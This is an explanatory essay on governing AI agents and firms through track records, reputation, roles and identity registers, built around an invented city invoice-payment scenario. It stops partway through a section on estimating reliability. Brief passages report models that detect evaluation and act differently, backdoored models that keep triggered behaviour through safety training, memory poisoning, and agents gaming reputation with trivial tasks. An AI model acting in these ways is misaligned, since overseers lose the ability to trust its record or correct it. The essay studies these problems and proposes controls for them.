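# Using Track Records, Reputation and Roles to Govern Agents over Time

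## Why judge agents and not only their acts

Anyone who depends on the work of others can govern it in two ways. One is to compare each act with a rule, as when a customs officer opens a parcel or an auditor tests a payment against a contract. The other is to judge the agent by its past behavior and use that judgment to decide how much it may do without asking. Banks lend on credit histories, for example, and online markets show buyers a seller's ratings. Most working systems combine the two, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

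In this field, an agent is any person, firm or AI system that acts and is assessed. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, treats trust and reputation as the foundation of delegation at scale. The paper is a proposal and does not report results.

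### A city and its invoices

An invented city lets AI agents settle its invoices (all figures are illustrative). Its vendors send 4,000 invoices a month. Three outside suppliers each provide and run an AI agent that compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, then pays it, holds it or queries it. Each supplier is its agent's operator and can change or replace the agent. A different company, the developer, usually trained the underlying model. The city gives each agent a role, which is a position with defined powers, duties and limits, whoever holds it. The role of "payer" might carry the power to pay up to €2,000, a duty to report suspected fraud, and no power to change a vendor's bank details.

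Each month the city stores evidence of what each agent has done: payments, corrections, complaints and audit findings. This evidence is the agent's track record. If the city condenses it into a grade and passes the grade to a neighbouring town, that grade is the agent's reputation.

An agent that handles 998 of 1,000 routine invoices correctly is highly reliable at routine invoices. Trustworthiness is reliability together with a disposition (a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances) to respect the interests of those who depend on the agent, even when nobody is looking. A very accurate agent could lack this disposition and pay its operator's sister company ahead of everyone else whenever that would go unnoticed. Trust is the city's willingness to depend on this agent for this task. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as a private threshold that each delegator sets,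 so an agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short for a high-stakes job.

### When checking the act is not enough

A little arithmetic shows where the agent enters the matter. Let *p* be the share of invoices an agent gets wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong payment, *d* the share of wrong payments that a check catches, and *c* the cost of a check. A check then saves *p × d × L* on average, and it earns its cost when

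*p × d × L > c*.

Suppose a clerk's check costs €5 and catches 90% of errors, and an uncaught error costs €600. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (0.9 × 600), a little under 1%. If an agent errs on 2% of invoices, each check saves €10.80 on average, so the city should check everything. If it errs on 0.2%, each check saves only €1.08, which is less than it costs. (The formula ignores any deterrent effect of checking.) So even where checks work well, the city has to estimate the agent's error rate, *p*, to decide how many to run.

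Four conditions push the city further towards judging the agent.

Some results are hard to verify. When an invoice arrives for forty hours of strategic advice, a clerk can confirm the sum and the signature but can hardly tell whether the advice was worth having. If *d* drops to 10%, a check on the 2% agent saves €1.20 and still costs €5. The city does better not to check, but it then carries an expected loss of €12 on every such invoice, which only a better agent can reduce. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that a delegator can hand over a mathematical proof without trusting anyone, because checking it is mechanical, while open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

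The harm from an agent's decision sometimes appears only years later. Suppose an agent working for a city pays for a roof repair based on a completion certificate, and the roof leaks three winters later. A review on the day of payment would have found nothing wrong. A track record doesn't reveal the harm any sooner, but it lets the city use what it has since learned about the agent's older approvals to decide how much to rely on its current ones.

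Some harm cannot be undone. A wrongly held invoice can be put right with an apology and perhaps a late fee, but money sent to a fraudster may be gone within the hour. When an act is irreversible, the first safeguard should be a check *before* it happens. The agent's record becomes important when no check can be made in time, or when the check would miss the error. A good record alone should not qualify an agent to make large irreversible payments. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a €500,000 transfer still carries an expected loss of €500 (these figures are also illustrative).

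The last condition is discretion that no rule can specify. Suppose cash runs short in December, and the agent must choose between paying a small cleaning firm that may not survive a delay and a utility that charges interest. The city can write rules for many such cases, but others will arise that the rules don't cover. An act-based check then has no standard to compare the act with, but the city can still ask whether the agent tends to choose as a sensible finance officer would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats accepting that the other party has some discretionary power as part of trusting them, and past a certain point more monitoring means less trust.

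The conditions that make an agent's acts hard to check also make it hard to build a track record. If nobody can tell whether the advice was worth paying for, nobody can record whether the agent was right to buy it. One solution is to investigate a few cases thoroughly. The city might pay an accountant to investigate thirty consultancy invoices, including interviews, and use the findings to help judge the agent's other nine hundred. This would be far too expensive if it only checked thirty payments, but it may be a cheap way to get evidence about the agent, provided that the same agent handles the rest. That requires the agent to have a persistent identity.

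A designer should also try to change the task before turning to records. Tomašev and colleagues recommend "contract-first decomposition", in which the delegator keeps splitting a task until someone can verify the outcome of each piece. The city could require consultants to bill for delivered reports rather than hours. That helps, but the part that matters is the quality of the advice, which can't be split into verifiable pieces.

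When acts are easy to verify, checking them is cheaper than judging agents by their records. Software can catch duplicate invoices, wrong totals and mismatched bank details for perhaps a cent each. With the illustrative figures above, such a check pays for itself even on an agent that errs once in 50,000 invoices, so the city should run it on every agent, whatever its record. Records also cost money, since somebody has to gather and store them and hear disputes about them.

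Checking acts is often fairer as well. A new supplier faces the same test as the incumbent, and a supplier whose agent did poor roof repairs does not lose the stationery work because of it. When the city rejects an invoice under a rule, the people affected can learn which rule it was and contest the facts, whereas an agent rejected because of its record has no particular act to defend.

### Predicting conduct and giving a reason for it

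A track record can help a city choose between agents and give their operators an incentive to do well. A city that knows how three agents handled last year's invoices can pick the one likely to do best next year. An operator who expects the city to consult the record has a reason to do well now. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation as both a predictive signal and an asset whose loss would cut an agent's future earnings.

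A track record can help predict an agent's behavior even if it gives the agent no incentive to improve. Suppose the city's auditors log suppliers' error rates but never tell the suppliers. The log helps the city choose between suppliers, but it doesn't change how they behave. A similar situation is common with AI agents, because the agent itself may have no stake in next year's contract. Any incentive the record creates then has to work through the operator, who can rewrite the instructions, replace the model or pay for more testing.

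A record can also encourage good conduct when it is nearly useless for prediction. Eleven past invoices reveal little about how a supplier will behave, yet the supplier may take great care over the twelfth because it will count towards its record. Or the incentive may work so well that every supplier behaves. Their records then look alike, and the city cannot tell which suppliers would be honest anyway and which are honest only for the sake of their records. It finds out when the incentive lapses, for example in the last month of a contract or when a single payment is large enough to be worth the lost business.

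The two jobs, selection and incentive, can also conflict. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Rewarding a clean record encourages this, which makes the record less predictive. I don't think this problem is fatal, but it means the designer has two sets of requirements to meet. For selection, the city needs evidence from tasks like the ones ahead, and suppliers must not be able to choose which tasks count. For incentive, someone who can change the agent's behavior must know about the record and stand to gain or lose by it.

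### Trust, reliance and character

Philosophers have long argued over what separates trust from mere reliance, and the answer affects what a record would need to show. Annette Baier observed that a trusted friend's failure can amount to betrayal, whereas a broken alarm clock only disappoints its owner. She explained the difference by arguing that trusting someone means counting on their goodwill. Onora O'Neill and others have replied that people can trust without presuming goodwill, as they arguably do with strangers.

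Russell Hardin bases trustworthiness on self-interest rather than goodwill. On his "encapsulated interest" account, a trustworthy person treats the other party's interests as part of her own because she wants the relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but few of them would call him trustworthy if they knew why. Katherine Hawley leaves motive out of her account. She holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that the person has a commitment to do it and will do it. The person is trustworthy in that respect if she keeps that commitment, which may come from a role.

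Hardin's and Hawley's accounts are the more useful for governance. Hardin's comes close to describing how a track record creates incentives, since the supplier looks after the city's interests because it wants the contract renewed. The objection to his account shows the limit of that incentive, which gives the supplier no reason to protect an interest if the city would never discover its neglect. Hawley's account suits AI agents because the city can compare an agent's conduct with the duties of its role without deciding whether software is capable of goodwill. A critic could answer that only the operator makes commitments. That would change who must answer for a breach, but not what conduct the city has to look for.

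Choung, David and Seberger (2023), in *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, adopt a standard division of trust in people into beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity. A track record readily shows ability, but it shows benevolence and integrity only where the agent had something to gain by behaving badly and thought it would get away with it. Most routine tasks, such as processing invoices, don't meet those conditions. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that frontier language models can detect when they are being evaluated and tailor their behaviour accordingly, so good conduct under test may be weak evidence of good conduct at work. The essay *Which comes first* observes that untrustworthy people also have to pretend to be trustworthy, so they withhold or doctor the evidence. It concludes that trust takes judgement about honesty, competence and reliability on incomplete evidence,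 rather than proof.

Agent-based assessment draws on virtue ethics, an older idea that starts from what makes a good person. Its main rival here is deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, which Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, describes as focusing on the action rather than the actor. He is writing about the people who build AI, not the systems. He argues that codes of principles have done little to change what developers do, whereas an honest developer will disclose a flaw even if no rule requires it. This restates the discretion condition in terms of character. Hagendorff argues for the virtues but does not test whether organisations can reliably produce such people.

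### The situationist objection

All of this assumes that agents have lasting dispositions worth recording. In the late 1990s the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew on experiments in social psychology to argue that people mostly lack such dispositions, at least the broad ones that words like "honest" and "compassionate" suggest.

*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) opens with an experiment by Isen and Levin in which a stranger dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime that the experimenters planted in the coin slot, 14 helped, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes two more studies that were central to the argument. When participants heard a woman apparently hurt in the next room, 70%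 of those who were alone went to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to give what they believed were lethal shocks.

Doris drew three theses from such work:

1. Differences between situations explain more of the variation in behaviour across a population than differences between people do. The safest forecast for one person is often that she will do what most others do in her place.
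2. Traits are not robust. Someone who acts honestly in one kind of situation may well not do so in another.
3. Good and bad dispositions live side by side in the same person.

Harman added that everyday judgements of character rest on the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of overlooking circumstances and crediting or blaming the person.

Critics have challenged both the evidence and its interpretation. The dime study had replication problems, although other work on mood and helping found a similar pattern. Philpot and colleagues, whose study the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, watched 219 surveillance recordings of real street aggression and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, a good deal more often than laboratory results would suggest. But on average 16 people were present and fewer than four intervened, so most individuals still stood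 by. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that the laboratory effects behind Harman's claim are widespread in ordinary judgements of people. Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, argues that on the traditional view, inconsistent conduct reveals obstacles to practical reasoning and not an absence of traits. This may rescue virtue ethics, but it is less help to a city, which loses the same money whether its supplier lacked integrity or had it and met an obstacle.

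Doris himself offers the most useful reply. He accepts that people can behave consistently over time across similar situations, and he calls the dispositions behind this consistency "local" traits. The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues found such patterns among children at a summer camp. One child seldom became verbally aggressive when a peer teased him, while another did so more often, and each child's behaviour changed with the situation in its own characteristic way.

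A record of routine invoices can therefore support a forecast about routine invoices, and a situationist would accept that forecast. It would be a mistake to conclude from a thousand correct stationery payments that the agent is trustworthy and then let it handle land purchases. Doris's first thesis is also a practical reason to change the situation in which agents work. Requiring a second signature for every change of bank details protects the city from both careless and dishonest agents, and it may cost less than finding a better agent.

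It is still troubling that something as small as a dime could change people's behaviour, because a designer would not think to record it. The city cannot know in advance which features of a situation matter, so it should record the circumstances (the deadline, the amount, whether anyone was watching) along with the results, and look again when the circumstances change. These experiments all studied humans, so we need separate evidence on how well an AI agent's conduct carries over from one task to the next.

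### The rule against proving an act by character

Courts have their own reasons to be wary of records. Rule 404 in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) bars using evidence of a person's character, or of their other crimes, wrongs or acts, to prove that they acted in character on a particular occasion. The drafting committee quoted a California law commission, which argued that such evidence proves little, distracts from what actually happened, and allows jurors to reward the good man and punish the bad one regardless of the facts. The committee also admitted that the rule, with its exceptions for criminal cases, owed more to history and experience than to logic.

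Yet licensing boards and employers routinely consider past conduct, and hardly anyone thinks this unjust. A trial concerns one past occasion, for which there may be witnesses and documents, and may lead to punishment, whereas a licence concerns many future occasions, about which no direct evidence can exist. Over many occasions, small differences in reliability also add up. The agent with a 2% error rate and the one with a 0.2% error rate will both very probably get any single invoice right, but over 4,000 invoices the first will make about 80 mistakes and the second about 8 (illustrative). The law allows past conduct to be considered in some cases of this kind. The drafting committee's notes give the example of an owner sued for negligently entrusting a car to an incompetent driver. The driver's competence is part of what the court must decide, so Rule 404 does not bar evidence of it. A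 city that gives an agent the power to make payments is in much the same position as the car's owner.

Suppose that a payment of €40,000 goes astray, and that either of those two agents, each handling half the invoices, could have sent it. Going by error rates alone, the odds are ten to one that the worse agent sent it. But a city that always blamed the worse agent would be wrong about once in eleven cases, and each time it would add the other agent's mistake to a record that was already the worse of the two. That record would then seem to justify blaming the same agent again. So the city should use the payment logs to establish which agent sent the money, and only then enter the finding in that agent's record and let it affect what the agent may pay next month.

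Keeping the two uses apart takes some discipline. *Character Assassination*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, reports that American courts admit evidence of other misdeeds in criminal trials every day, under the part of Rule 404 that allows it for purposes such as showing motive, knowledge or the absence of mistake. Some of those purposes are sound for the city too. If the supplier claims that the stray payment was a freak accident, three earlier warnings about the same fault are fair evidence that it knew about the problem.

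## Deciding whose record it is

When the city traces a stray €40,000 payment to one agent, a clerk has to enter the finding in somebody's record. That record could belong to the supplier, the product named in the contract, the underlying model, or the particular process that was running at the time. The entry will help next year only if the record's owner still exists, still resembles what the city observed, and cannot abandon the record. If suppliers can drop their records at will, only the good ones will remain, and the city will learn little from them.

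### The price of cheap names

Whitewashing is the usual name for dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the harm to everyone else in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs each period, and each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator loses 1. After each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and is replaced by newcomers. Everyone can look up what any name has done, but a new name is free, and a player who takes one looks exactly like a newcomer.

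If names are permanent, mild punishment is enough to sustain cooperation. Players defect for one round against anyone who has just misbehaved and otherwise cooperate. If players can change names freely, an offender can return as a newcomer and be treated well. The players could all threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one accidental defection or one vandal would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick therefore looked for arrangements that survive a small rate of mistakes. They found one called "paying your dues", in which established players defect against newcomers some or all of the time, and newcomers put up with it. Players then keep their names because changing them would mean being treated as newcomers again.

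They proved that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population with rare mistakes. Where full cooperation would earn each player 1 per period, the best achievable average is

*1 − α/(2 − α)*.

If a tenth of the players leave each period, this comes to about 0.95, and the average player loses roughly half a unit over a lifetime of ten periods. Players can still cooperate when new names are easy to get, but only if they distrust newcomers, including honest ones.

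Dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods. The city might pay a new supplier a lower fee for six months, or limit its agent to small invoices at first. In the model, starting with low stakes is less efficient than dues that go to established players, because it wastes value that those dues would only transfer. But the model includes reputation only as a motive for good conduct and leaves out differences in skill. A slow start also helps the city learn how good an agent is, which may justify the waste.

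An entry fee would have the same effect as dues, though a fee high enough to deter a rich offender may exclude a poor honest newcomer. A bond that offenders forfeit needs an authority to decide who has offended. Friedman and Resnick preferred a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which an intermediary issues to each person at most once per community. Using a cryptographic blind signature, the intermediary can certify the identifier without seeing it. Players then keep their privacy but can't discard their records, and full cooperation returns, apart from the mistakes.

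### Many names at once

A whitewasher uses one identity after another. In a Sybil attack, someone uses many false identities at the same time to distort a system that counts them. For instance, a supplier might open forty fake customer accounts on a marketplace and use each one to praise its own invoice agent.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows how hard it is to stop one participant from posing as many. A computer on a network receives only messages from strangers, so it can tell two of them apart only by setting a task that one alone could not complete. A participant with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can then pass as ten. If the tests aren't simultaneous, one attacker can take them in turn and pass as any number. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help, because once there are enough false members, they can vouch for an unlimited number of others.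 Without a central authority to certify identities, preventing the attack would require all participants to have nearly equal resources and to be tested at the same time, which Douceur considered unrealistic in a large system.

The city can ask each supplier for a company registration number and the names of its owners, but it loses that advantage when it imports ratings from a marketplace where anyone can open an account.

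A better scoring formula can help only up to a point. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is proof against Sybil attacks, except for trivial functions such as one that gives everyone the same score. Symmetry, as the computer scientist Traupman explains it, means that relabeling the participants doesn't change the scores, so only the pattern of ratings matters. An attacker can therefore use false identities to copy the entire network, including its best-rated member, and a symmetric function must give that member's copy the same score as the original.

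The theorem does not cover asymmetric formulas, which start from someone the user already trusts, and Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which these are sybilproof. *Anduin* (2026) applies the idea to marketplaces for AI agents. It scores an unfamiliar provider by tracing links from the buyer through providers the buyer has already used, then through those providers' other customers, to the unfamiliar one. That score can never exceed the total the buyer itself has settled with providers it knows, however many fake accounts join in. The drawbacks are that each buyer sees different scores and that providers that reach the ceiling get the same score. *MeritRank* (2022) gives some reason for caution about all such formulas. It reports Sybil attacks on three kinds of personalised formula that earlier work had considered tolerant, including one based on maximum flow, the mathematical idea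 that *Anduin* also uses.

### When the agent is software

An AI agent can keep its name and become something else, because its operator can quickly replace any part of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model plus the software that runs it step by step and gives it access to tools and memory. An agent's configuration is the combination of its model, instructions, tools, memory and surrounding code.

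Conversely, one configuration, or most of one, sometimes runs under many names. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a survey in which most agent products relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. If the city's three suppliers all use the same model, their records are less independent than they look. A weakness in reading handwritten totals would appear in all three, and changing supplier would not fix it.

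Suppose a supplier's agent settled 16,000 invoices last year and got 48 of them wrong, or 0.3%. Auditors traced 30 of the errors to the model, which had misread scanned documents; 12 to the code that matches invoices with purchase orders; and 6 to an outdated vendor list that the supplier maintains. The supplier then replaces the model.

The 18 errors from the code and the list still count, because their causes are still in place. The 30 misreadings are evidence only about the old model, which is gone. The same is true of any evidence of that model's restraint, such as its never having paid the supplier's sister company early. The city's knowledge of the supplier itself still applies in full, including how fast it repaired faults and whether it announced the new model in advance.

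The city can also run the new model on all 16,000 old invoices before letting it pay anyone, since it now knows the right decision for most of them. Suppose the new model reads 26 of the 30 problem documents correctly but misreads 9 others that its predecessor read correctly. Misreadings fall from 30 to 13, but the city could not have predicted those 9 from the old record. The supplier may have tuned the new model on these invoices, so the city should also include some that the other two suppliers' agents handled.

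### The case against reputation for AI agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek think this kind of salvage misses a deeper problem. Their paper, presented at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, argues that reputation cannot govern language-model agents at all. They describe reputation as a loop in which a community observes conduct, rewards or punishes it, and so shapes what the agent does next. The loop has eight preconditions:

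1. Persistent identity: the agent that earned the ratings is the one that people meet later.
2. Behavioural continuity: past conduct predicts future conduct.
3. Iteration: the same parties deal with each other repeatedly.
4. Memory: the agent and the community both retain what happened.
5. Observability: third parties can see the conduct or get reliable reports of it.
6. Sanction sensitivity: the agent experiences a damaged reputation as a cost.
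7. Costly identity: a fresh start is expensive.
8. Social learning: others notice the consequences and adjust their own conduct.

Hu and colleagues argue that humans roughly meet these conditions because each has a body that persists, can suffer and is hard to copy. They compare an AI agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder. Courts have long struggled to decide which of such a person's identities signed a contract or committed an offence. In their view, AI agents fail to meet the conditions in four ways.

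Agents lack *identifiability* because existing schemes attach a name to a container, such as a digital wallet or a network address, without verifying the agent's configuration. An operator can change the configuration behind a well-rated name, or delete a badly rated agent and start an identical one in seconds. Someone can also clone a trusted agent, alter the clone and use its resemblance to the original to gain trust.

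They lack *predictability*, because new instructions can give the same model a different character, and ordinary use can shift it too. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, therapy-style and philosophical conversations sped up a model's drift from its trained persona about sevenfold. Providers also update models without notice. A model may also behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards, in which case even an accurate log is a misleading sample of its behavior.

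*Credibility* fails as a result, because the score no longer tracks the behaviour it is supposed to measure. An agent can complete thousands of trivial tasks in a few hours, then use its score to win a large one. Users delegate more than they should, and people blame failures on the score, for which nobody is responsible, rather than on the operators.

The last failure concerns *rehabilitability*. A deployed model's weights don't change with experience, and its operator can wipe its external memory, so a sanction may leave no trace in the agent that received it. Attackers can also write to that memory. In another study the paper cites, they planted false memories with 98.2% success just by sending the agent queries.

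Hu and colleagues would therefore replace reputation with controls that work before or during an agent's actions. "Configuration binding" ties an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change to these triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. Monitoring software compares the agent's conduct with its declared specification and checks for sudden changes in behaviour. If the agent deviates, the system automatically restricts or stops it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how small a change should trigger re-evaluation, and that nobody has explored how these mechanisms would work together.

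### How much of the argument holds

The paper relies on other people's experiments and theorems, runs no tests of its own, and overstates some of the theory. Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation continues, though less efficiently, when new names are free, but the paper says at one point that they proved it collapses. It also says that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for AI agents, but Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out only symmetric ones.

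A larger difficulty is that sanction sensitivity and social learning matter only when a record serves as an incentive, and the city can also use a record purely for prediction. Hu and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that updates, shifting personas and removable memory also make records less reliable for prediction. They are right, but a less reliable record can still be useful. Their own remedy of resetting a reputation after a change makes sense only if the reputation is informative while the configuration stays the same.

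Frozen weights make an agent less suited to punishment but easier to examine. The city can test a copy of the agent in ways it could not test a human applicant, giving it the same invoice a thousand times, resetting it after each run, and changing the vendor's name or adding a note that the audit has ended. The authors reply that some models can conceal what they would do. They cite experiments in which models behaved well until a trigger appeared and kept this habit through safety training, and a theoretical result that for any behaviour the base model is capable of, some prompt can elicit it. This is a serious objection to using such tests to predict an agent's conduct in rare, tempting situations, but a much weaker objection to using them to forecast how many ordinary invoices it will misread.

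The city can provide motivation by sanctioning the operator. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, notes that American statutes have since the 1990s attributed the acts of automated agents to the people who deploy them, and that a 2024 United Nations model law does the same for newer autonomous systems. Establishing the facts is still hard when several agents contributed to the outcome.

Hu and colleagues accept that sanctions on operators work today but expect them to weaken in stages. As chains of delegation lengthen, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely understand or control. Eventually an agent may have no accountable owner, because another agent launched it or its owner abandoned it while it was still running. Some agents already control their own digital wallets and pay for their own operation.

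These cases are a reason to restrict who may take part. The city can refuse the role of payer to any agent without an accountable operator, and it can require that operator to be able to change or stop the agent, so that the city doesn't sanction a bystander. Refusing the role doesn't protect the city from an ownerless agent that sends it forged invoices, because that agent never asked for a contract. The city needs the act-based checks that Hu and colleagues favour against such an agent.

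They also concede a good deal in their reply about companies. They say reputation works on companies, which have no bodies either, because their shareholders and executives have something to lose. An AI agent whose operator has posted a deposit is in a similar position. They also report that reputation worked in RepuNet, a simulated community of AI agents, and attribute this to its persistent identities, stable configurations and lack of attackers. A city can require the first two by contract, but nobody can guarantee any of the three on the open internet.

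### Four possible owners

Each candidate for the record's ownership captures something that the others miss.

| Owner of the record | What it helps predict | Whom the city can sanction | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance (one active copy) | Little beyond the current session | Nobody, as stopping a copy costs almost nothing | Start another copy |
| Configuration | Reliability on similar tasks while it stays fixed | Nobody directly, though the city can withdraw its approval | Make a trivial change, or run it under another name |
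| Operator | Care in testing, supervising, reporting and repairing | The operator, through its fees, deposit and contract | Set up a new company |
| Developer | Faults shared by every agent on its models, and its handling of updates | The developer, if the city has a contract with it or a regulator steps in | Retire a model and release it under a new name |

The main record should belong to the operator, because the operator decides how the agent changes and lasts longest among the parties that the city can readily sanction. The city should also keep a separate record under the operator's name for each configuration, marked with the exact model version so that the city can spot an error that all three suppliers have inherited from one developer. Instance numbers belong in the payment logs, where they help show which copy sent the money.

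Liu reaches a similar arrangement for personal AI systems, in which identity and reputation belong to a legally responsible person together with a permanent ledger, and the agents that write in the ledger are interchangeable. Liu admits that nothing stops one person from running several such identities. If a supplier with a bad record closes and its directors open another firm the next week, the city faces Friedman and Resnick's problem again, this time with companies. It can judge the new firm by the records of its owners and directors, and ask any firm without a history for a larger deposit.

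### Identifiers and registers

To keep such records, the city must be able to connect a payment to an agent, the agent to its configuration, and both to a company it can sue. No existing scheme that Hu and colleagues review does all of this. Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed lasting identifiers for agents, similar to aircraft tail numbers. These would carry the deployer's identity, safety certificates and incident history. Hu and colleagues object that an aircraft needs new certification after a modification, whereas an operator can alter an agent without leaving a visible trace. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, attaches reputation to a digital wallet, so an operator can change the software behind the wallet and keep the reputation. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent presents a card written by its own provider, and the protocol is designed to hide how the agent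 works.

Configuration binding would fill that gap. Hu and colleagues consider the most serious current effort to be one that uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an operator prove it is running the approved configuration without disclosing the details. Such a proof shows that the configuration hasn't changed, but not whether it is any good or who will pay if it isn't.

To establish who will pay, Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants the law to require every autonomous agent that acts in the market to have a durable identity on a public register. If the law holds users or developers liable, the register would link the agent to one of them, much as a company must name someone to receive legal papers. If the law one day lets agents own property and be sued, the register would record their assets and obligations. Private registers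 could serve their own members, but Hadfield argues that third parties need a public one. In the city's case, a vendor whose money went astray would need to know whom to sue even though it never joined the suppliers' marketplace.

Hadfield's proposal would require those who deal with agents to help enforce registration by checking it, as employers check that a new worker may legally work. A regulator could then shut an agent out of the market by revoking its registration. Hadfield also wants developers to register their most advanced models and to tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested them. These remain proposals, and in August 2026 Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps in the field. Until such standards exist, the city can put the same requirements in its contracts: a named legal entity, a fixed identifier for each configuration,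 notice before any change, and a right to inspect.

### How much of the record survives a change

The city can then apply one rule: evidence from before a change still counts to the extent that the cause of the behaviour remains. For the invoice agents, the rule has the following results.

| Change | How much of the record survives |
|---|---|
| New copy of the same configuration | All of it |
| New name or new company, same people in charge | All of it, good and bad |
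| Edited instructions or memory | All of it for tasks that the edit cannot affect; for the rest, a starting estimate until the agent passes a rerun of old cases |
| New tool or wider powers | All of it for the old tasks if a rerun shows no change; none for the new powers |
| New model | The operator's record and the faults of unchanged parts; the old error rate is only a starting estimate |
| New operator, same configuration | The test results and error rates; nothing about supervision, honesty or repair |

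Hu and colleagues would reset an agent's reputation after any change. This rule is simple, but it creates bad incentives. An operator with a good record would delay security fixes to avoid losing it, and an operator with a bad record could clear it with a trivial edit to the instructions. Evidence of errors should therefore stay on the record until the operator shows that the change has removed their cause. In the example, the 30 misreadings leave the active record once the new model has passed its rerun, while the 12 matching errors stay until somebody repairs the code.

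An operator that hides a change should lose the benefit of the configuration's good record, and the concealment should go on the operator's own record. The city can send each agent the same fifty old invoices every week and investigate when the answers shift, which would help catch both hidden changes and updates that the developer made without telling the operator. It should also compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not just the previous one. Otherwise an operator could replace the whole agent through twenty small changes, none of which seemed big enough to test.

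## Estimating reliability from past conduct

The city now keeps a record for each supplier, with a separate file for each configuration of its agent. Before acting on a file, the city has to estimate how often the agent will make mistakes on future invoices, and how far off that estimate might be.

### What to record

The city should count the invoices an agent handles as well as the ones it gets wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows why, using incidents with self-driving cars. The monthly number of incidents rose very slightly between 2014 and 2025, while the number per million miles fell over the four years for which the study had Californian mileage. Neither trend was statistically significant and the periods differ, so they are weak evidence about the cars' safety. But a reader with only the incident count could not have calculated a rate.

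Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a standard entry for each task an AI agent completes: the agent, the task, the kind of check, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or reversal. "Strength" is a ranking, in which an automated scan of some code counts for less than running tests on it, and tests count for less than an expert who tries to break it. The paper is a design and reports no trials. Tomašev and colleagues list traits of the task itself that matter when delegating, including its complexity, the harm a failure would do, and whether anyone could undo the result. For the city, an entry might look like this (figures illustrative):

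| What to record | Example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Construction invoice, paid in stages | Keeps unlike tasks apart |
| Difficulty | Handwritten delivery note, three part-deliveries | Allows a fair comparison between agents |
| Stakes | €18,000, hard to recover after a day | Separates costly errors from trivial ones |
| Outcome | Overpaid by €1,800 | Supplies the count of errors |
| How the city checked | A clerk read the contract | Separates a confirmed success from mere silence |
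| Near misses | Agent approved a duplicate, which the bank blocked | Reveals faults before they cost money |
| Conduct | Agent paid without opening the delivery note | Reveals results that were right by luck |

Record keepers can easily neglect to note which outcomes were checked. Suppose an agent settles 1,000 invoices, and auditors examine 100 of them at random and find two errors. The agent's record should show 98 successes in 100 checked invoices, with 900 outcomes unknown. Recording 998 successes in 1,000 would count the unchecked invoices as correct merely because no one had complained about them.

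Near misses are useful because they are usually more common than losses. The duplicate payment that the bank blocked cost nothing, but it probably has the same cause as one that would get through. An agent's conduct can also reveal a fault before it causes a loss. If an agent pays without reading the delivery note, its results will look fine until a vendor ships half an order. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how an agent acts throughout a task, not just the final result.

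The city should take as much of this evidence as it can from fixed fields in its own logs, rather than from the supplier's description. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crash reports that operators of driverless cars had written for the American road-safety regulator. According to the damage data, the driverless car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. Working from the operators' narratives, the model classified only 7 of those 26 that way, although its instructions were to use the points of contact alone. In at least 18% of the crashes that set off an airbag, the narrative did not mention the airbag.

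Even a fixed field can measure the wrong thing. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the driverless car needed a tow, and 159 after which the other party did. Operators tow any driverless car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage, so it would be a mistake to treat the higher count as evidence of heavy damage to those cars. The city would make the same mistake if it compared holds from two suppliers' agents when one puts an invoice on "hold" because it suspects fraud and the other does so whenever its software restarts.

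### From a count to an estimate

An agent with 10 successes in 10 tasks has a higher success rate (100%) than one with 980 in 1,000 (98%), but few people would prefer the first agent on that evidence. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) offers a simple way to take the amount of evidence into account.

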